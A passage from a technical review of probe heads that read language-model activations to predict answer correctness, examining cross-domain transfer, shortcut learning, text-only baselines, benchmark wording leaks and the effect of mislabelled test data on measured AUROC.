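This doesn't contradict Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Gnosis has 5 million weights, so it could learn a separate rule for each subject and recognise which one applies. It also reads the written solution, while the trivia heads saw only the question. Gnosis shows some transfer to MMLU-Pro, which it never trained on, but those academic questions draw on both factual recall and calculation. They are therefore closer to its training data than GSM8K is to trivia. A direct test would be to train Gnosis on trivia alone and score it on mathematics.

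Ghasemabadi and Niu used a head trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers from two larger models in the same family.

| Answers from | Questions | Head trained on Qwen3 1.7B | Head trained on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | Mathematics | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.86 |
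| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Moving heads to a sibling model lowered performance by at most 0.03, far less than moving the linear heads from trivia to GSM8K did. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, and less well from a model that reasons at length to one that answers directly.

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that errors have the same structure inside models of different sizes, but there is a simpler explanation for their result. The small model's head couldn't take the larger models' longer activation vectors as input, so presumably the small model read the larger model's answer and the head read the small model's activations. In that case the head judges the text of the answer, and whether a solution is right doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The result provides little evidence about whether factual and mathematical correctness share a direction,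 because the subjects were the same in training and testing.

Labelled data can lose almost all its value when the subject changes. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, a logistic regression trained on hidden states from one domain, with up to 30,000 labelled answers, averaged an AUROC of 0.739 on other domains. The untrained score, which only averages how widely attention spreads, reached 0.736 across five models and five datasets.

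### Why a shortcut doesn't average out

Within a single source of questions, correctness usually correlates with other properties of the questions. A model may do worse on questions about sport than on those about geography, or on long questions than on short ones. A head that learns the topic or length will then predict correctness fairly well without detecting anything about the particular answer. Question difficulty is one such shortcut, and in the looped-model study it accounted for much of what a head predicted across questions.

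Take a difference-of-means head on activations with equal variance in all directions. Suppose the difference between the class means has two perpendicular parts, one of length G that reflects what the model knows and holds everywhere, and one of length K that comes from the shortcut and holds only in the training source. With unlimited data the head learns their sum. On the training source,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{G^2 + K^2}{2}}\right),$$

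and on a new source where the shortcut no longer predicts anything,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G^2}{\sqrt{2\,(G^2 + K^2)}}\right).$$

The second expression has the same form as the formula for a small training set, with K² in place of the noise term. Unlike the noise term, K² does not shrink as examples are added. If G and K are both 1, the head scores 0.84 in-domain and 0.69 out of domain. A head that used only the first part would score 0.76 in both cases, so a developer who compared the two heads in-domain would pick the one that does worse out of domain.

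If the shortcut is reversed in the new source, the numerator becomes G² − K², and a strong shortcut pushes AUROC below 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found some AUROCs below 0.5 when they trained DRIFT, their head built from differences between layers, on one benchmark and tested it on another. On HaluBench, heads trained on three other benchmarks scored 0.307, 0.327 and 0.346, so reversing their scores would have given AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69. A head trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 there, and one trained on HaluBench itself scored 0.804. The paper's main results give 0.915 for HaluBench, so the transfer test probably used a weaker version of the head.

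### Classifiers that read only text

A developer can measure how much of a head's success could come from wording by training a classifier on the text alone. Liu and colleagues did this for BEATRICE, using the same training questions. Their simplest classifier was a logistic regression on word counts that give rare words more weight, and their strongest was a fine-tuned language model with 110 million weights. Each classifier read the question, the answer and any supporting passage. The table shows AUROC, and its last three columns cover datasets that no classifier trained on.

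| Classifier | Passages | In-domain | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | no | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned text model | no | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| Hidden-state encoder | no | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| BEATRICE | no | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuned text model | yes | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
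| BEATRICE | yes | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

On in-domain questions, the text classifiers score close to BEATRICE and the hidden-state encoder. When the model answers from memory, the fine-tuned classifier is only 0.008 behind BEATRICE and 0.003 behind the encoder. It beats Azaria and Mitchell's network, which reads activations and scores 0.795. From the in-domain results alone, you could reasonably doubt that the activations contribute anything.

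The result differs on the other datasets, where the hidden-state encoder leads the fine-tuned text model by 0.024 on Natural Questions and by 0.094 on TriviaQA. With passages, the text model drops to 0.620 on Natural Questions, below even the word counts. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to links between the form of an answer and its correctness that hold only in the training datasets. Such links are more useful on the pooled in-domain test, because recognising the dataset is enough for an AUROC of 0.77 with passages there but does not help on a test set drawn from one source.

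Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two text classifiers that take embeddings of the question as input. Boosted decision trees, the more flexible of the two, beat logistic regression on trivia by 0.04 to 0.09 for all six models, but did worse on cities and on notable people for all six. The trees also beat the activation head on trivia for every model. A larger classifier that does better in-domain may therefore have learned more shortcuts, which is a reason to repeat any comparison of head sizes on a second source.

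Comparing a head with a trivial baseline isn't enough. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on signals from inside the model at the first token of its answer. One forest classified 78% of Llama 2 13B's trivia answers correctly, while always guessing the more common label would have been right 59% of the time. But a classifier given only the topic of each question would probably beat that baseline too.

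The results outside the training datasets are good evidence that hidden states add something to the text, but they don't show that this is the model's knowledge of itself. The frozen model behind BEATRICE has about 9 billion weights, roughly 80 times as many as the text model, so its activations may reflect a better understanding of the question and answer. A stronger control would train a head on the activations of a different model of similar size reading the same text. The sibling results for Gnosis come close to this control, and there the outside reader lost no more than 0.03.

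### Benchmarks whose wording reveals the label

Shortcuts are worst when a benchmark supplies the answers itself. HaluEval, for example, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT wrote, and the false answers can differ from the correct ones in style as well as truth.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this with a score that ignores the language model and compares the weighted word counts of an answer with those of the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal benchmark, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Nobody could use this score in practice because it needs the reference answer, but they report that the prompts in these four benchmarks contain both the correct and the false answer, so a head could make a similar comparison through the activations.

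DRIFT's head seems to have learned the wording of HaluEval's prepared answers. It scored 0.96 on them but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. A learning curve on the prepared answers would have looked excellent. Khazem's curve for free-energy features, which reached 0.84 with 100 examples, also comes from HaluEval, so its fast rise may partly reflect how easily a head learns the wording. Not every head learned the wording, and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's method scored only 0.54 on the same prepared answers, perhaps because it reads a single token while DRIFT averages over the whole answer.

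Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report evidence that activations contain information beyond wording. On HaluBench, which they class as freely generated text, both of these heads scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.77 for the word-count score. Each head averaged 0.88 across twelve models. But HaluBench mixes questions from several fields, and if some fields have more errors than others, part of a head's lead could come from detecting the field.

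The heads did no better than chance on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages, where human experts marked the unfaithful ones. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.47 and the other head 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the low scores on this benchmark a detection ceiling, but it has only 500 responses, 153 of them in the smaller class. If a difference-of-means head could reach 0.75 with unlimited data, the finite-sample formula predicts that it would score 0.53 after training on 400 of the 500 responses, assuming the signal is spread evenly over all 8,192 dimensions. DRIFT's 0.47 is within chance variation of that prediction. The activations may well contain nothing useful here, but these heads could also be undertrained.

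### Wrong labels in the test set

Mistakes in the test labels lower the measured AUROC even if the head is perfect. Let A be the head's true AUROC. Suppose a fraction a of the answers marked correct are really wrong, and a fraction b of those marked wrong are really correct. Assume also that these mistakes are unrelated to the head's scores.

To measure AUROC, draw one answer marked correct and one marked wrong. There are four possibilities:

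- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the head orders the pair correctly with probability A.
- With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and the order counts as correct with probability 1 − A.
- With probability (1 − a)b, both answers are really correct, so the head does no better than a coin toss.
- With probability a(1 − b), both answers are really wrong, and again the chance is one half.

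Adding these up and subtracting one half gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The factor is close to 1 when right and wrong answers are equally common, but it can be much smaller when wrong answers are rare. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 answers are wrong and 2% of the labels are flipped. Of the 680 answers marked wrong, 190 (28%) are actually correct, while only 10 of the 9,320 marked correct are actually wrong. This makes the factor 0.72, so a head with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have an AUROC of 0.79.

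| Answers that are really wrong | Marked errors that are really correct | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.90 | Measured AUROC of a perfect head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

If a developer upgrades the frozen model and its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the measured AUROC drops by 0.08 even if the new head is as good as the old one.

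More labelled answers can make up for such mistakes in the training set, but not in the test set. In the example with 5% errors, the learning curve flattens at 0.79 for both small and large heads, which looks just like a plateau caused by missing information.

As with training labels, rechecking only the answers marked wrong fixes most of the problem. A developer who can't reread all 680 could check 100 of them and correct the AUROC with the formula. If 28 of the 100 turned out to be correct, a measured AUROC of 0.79 would become 0.90, but because the sample is small, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.96.

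Real labelling mistakes often aren't random, and when they aren't, the measured AUROC can be too high instead. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* labelled answers on several datasets by exact matching, which tends to reject correct answers that contain extra words. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged 48 tokens, compared with 8 to 19 for the other models. If many of its longer answers were correct but failed the match, a head could score well by detecting long answers, and more labels of the same kind would make it better at this. The formula can't correct for such mistakes because they depend on something the head can detect.

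### Disputed answers

Liu and colleagues labelled their data more carefully than most. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights compared each answer with the reference three times, under different instructions. The first instructions were to be strict and reject partial answers to specific questions, the second to accept any common alias or short name for the right entity, and the third to work out what the question asks for before comparing. They kept an answer only if all three verdicts agreed, which removed 2.3% of the examples. They also marked 100 of the remaining evaluation items by hand without seeing the verdicts, half answered from memory and half with passages, and agreed with the judge on 98.

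The labels are accurate enough for most of the results. But two disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and that range matters where errors are rare. On HotpotQA with passages, where only 6.6% of the answers are marked wrong, the check is too small to show whether BEATRICE is mediocre or excellent. Its measured AUROC is 0.829. If 2% of the labels were flipped at random, about 29% of the marked errors would be correct answers and the true AUROC would be about 0.96. If 0.2% were flipped, it would be 0.84. The judge may also have been right in both disagreements and the human wrong.

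Removing disputed answers could bias the result in the other direction. They are likely to be partial answers, vague names, and dates less precise than the reference. A deployed system has to score these like any others. Suppose 2.3% of the HotpotQA answers had been disputed, all of them were wrong, and the head couldn't distinguish them from correct answers. They would make up about a quarter of all errors, and putting them back would lower the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.74. With answers from memory, where 62% are wrong, the same assumptions would lower the AUROC by only 0.01.

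Liu and colleagues also ran a test that kept every answer and settled disputes by majority vote. It used 3,000 questions, 500 from each of the six datasets, and BEATRICE scored 0.891 overall, 0.039 ahead of the next best method. Compared with the main results, its AUROC fell on five of the six datasets, by between 0.03 and 0.12. The drop can't be attributed to the disputed answers alone, because the test also replaced the datasets' own passages with ones from a search system, which changed many of the model's answers.

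HotpotQA was the exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.864 while its error rate rose from 6.6% to 49%. The formula predicts this rise in AUROC if a few wrong labels had lowered the first value, but the errors themselves had also changed. Separating these effects would require keeping the original passages, marking the disputed answers by hand and computing the AUROC with and without them.
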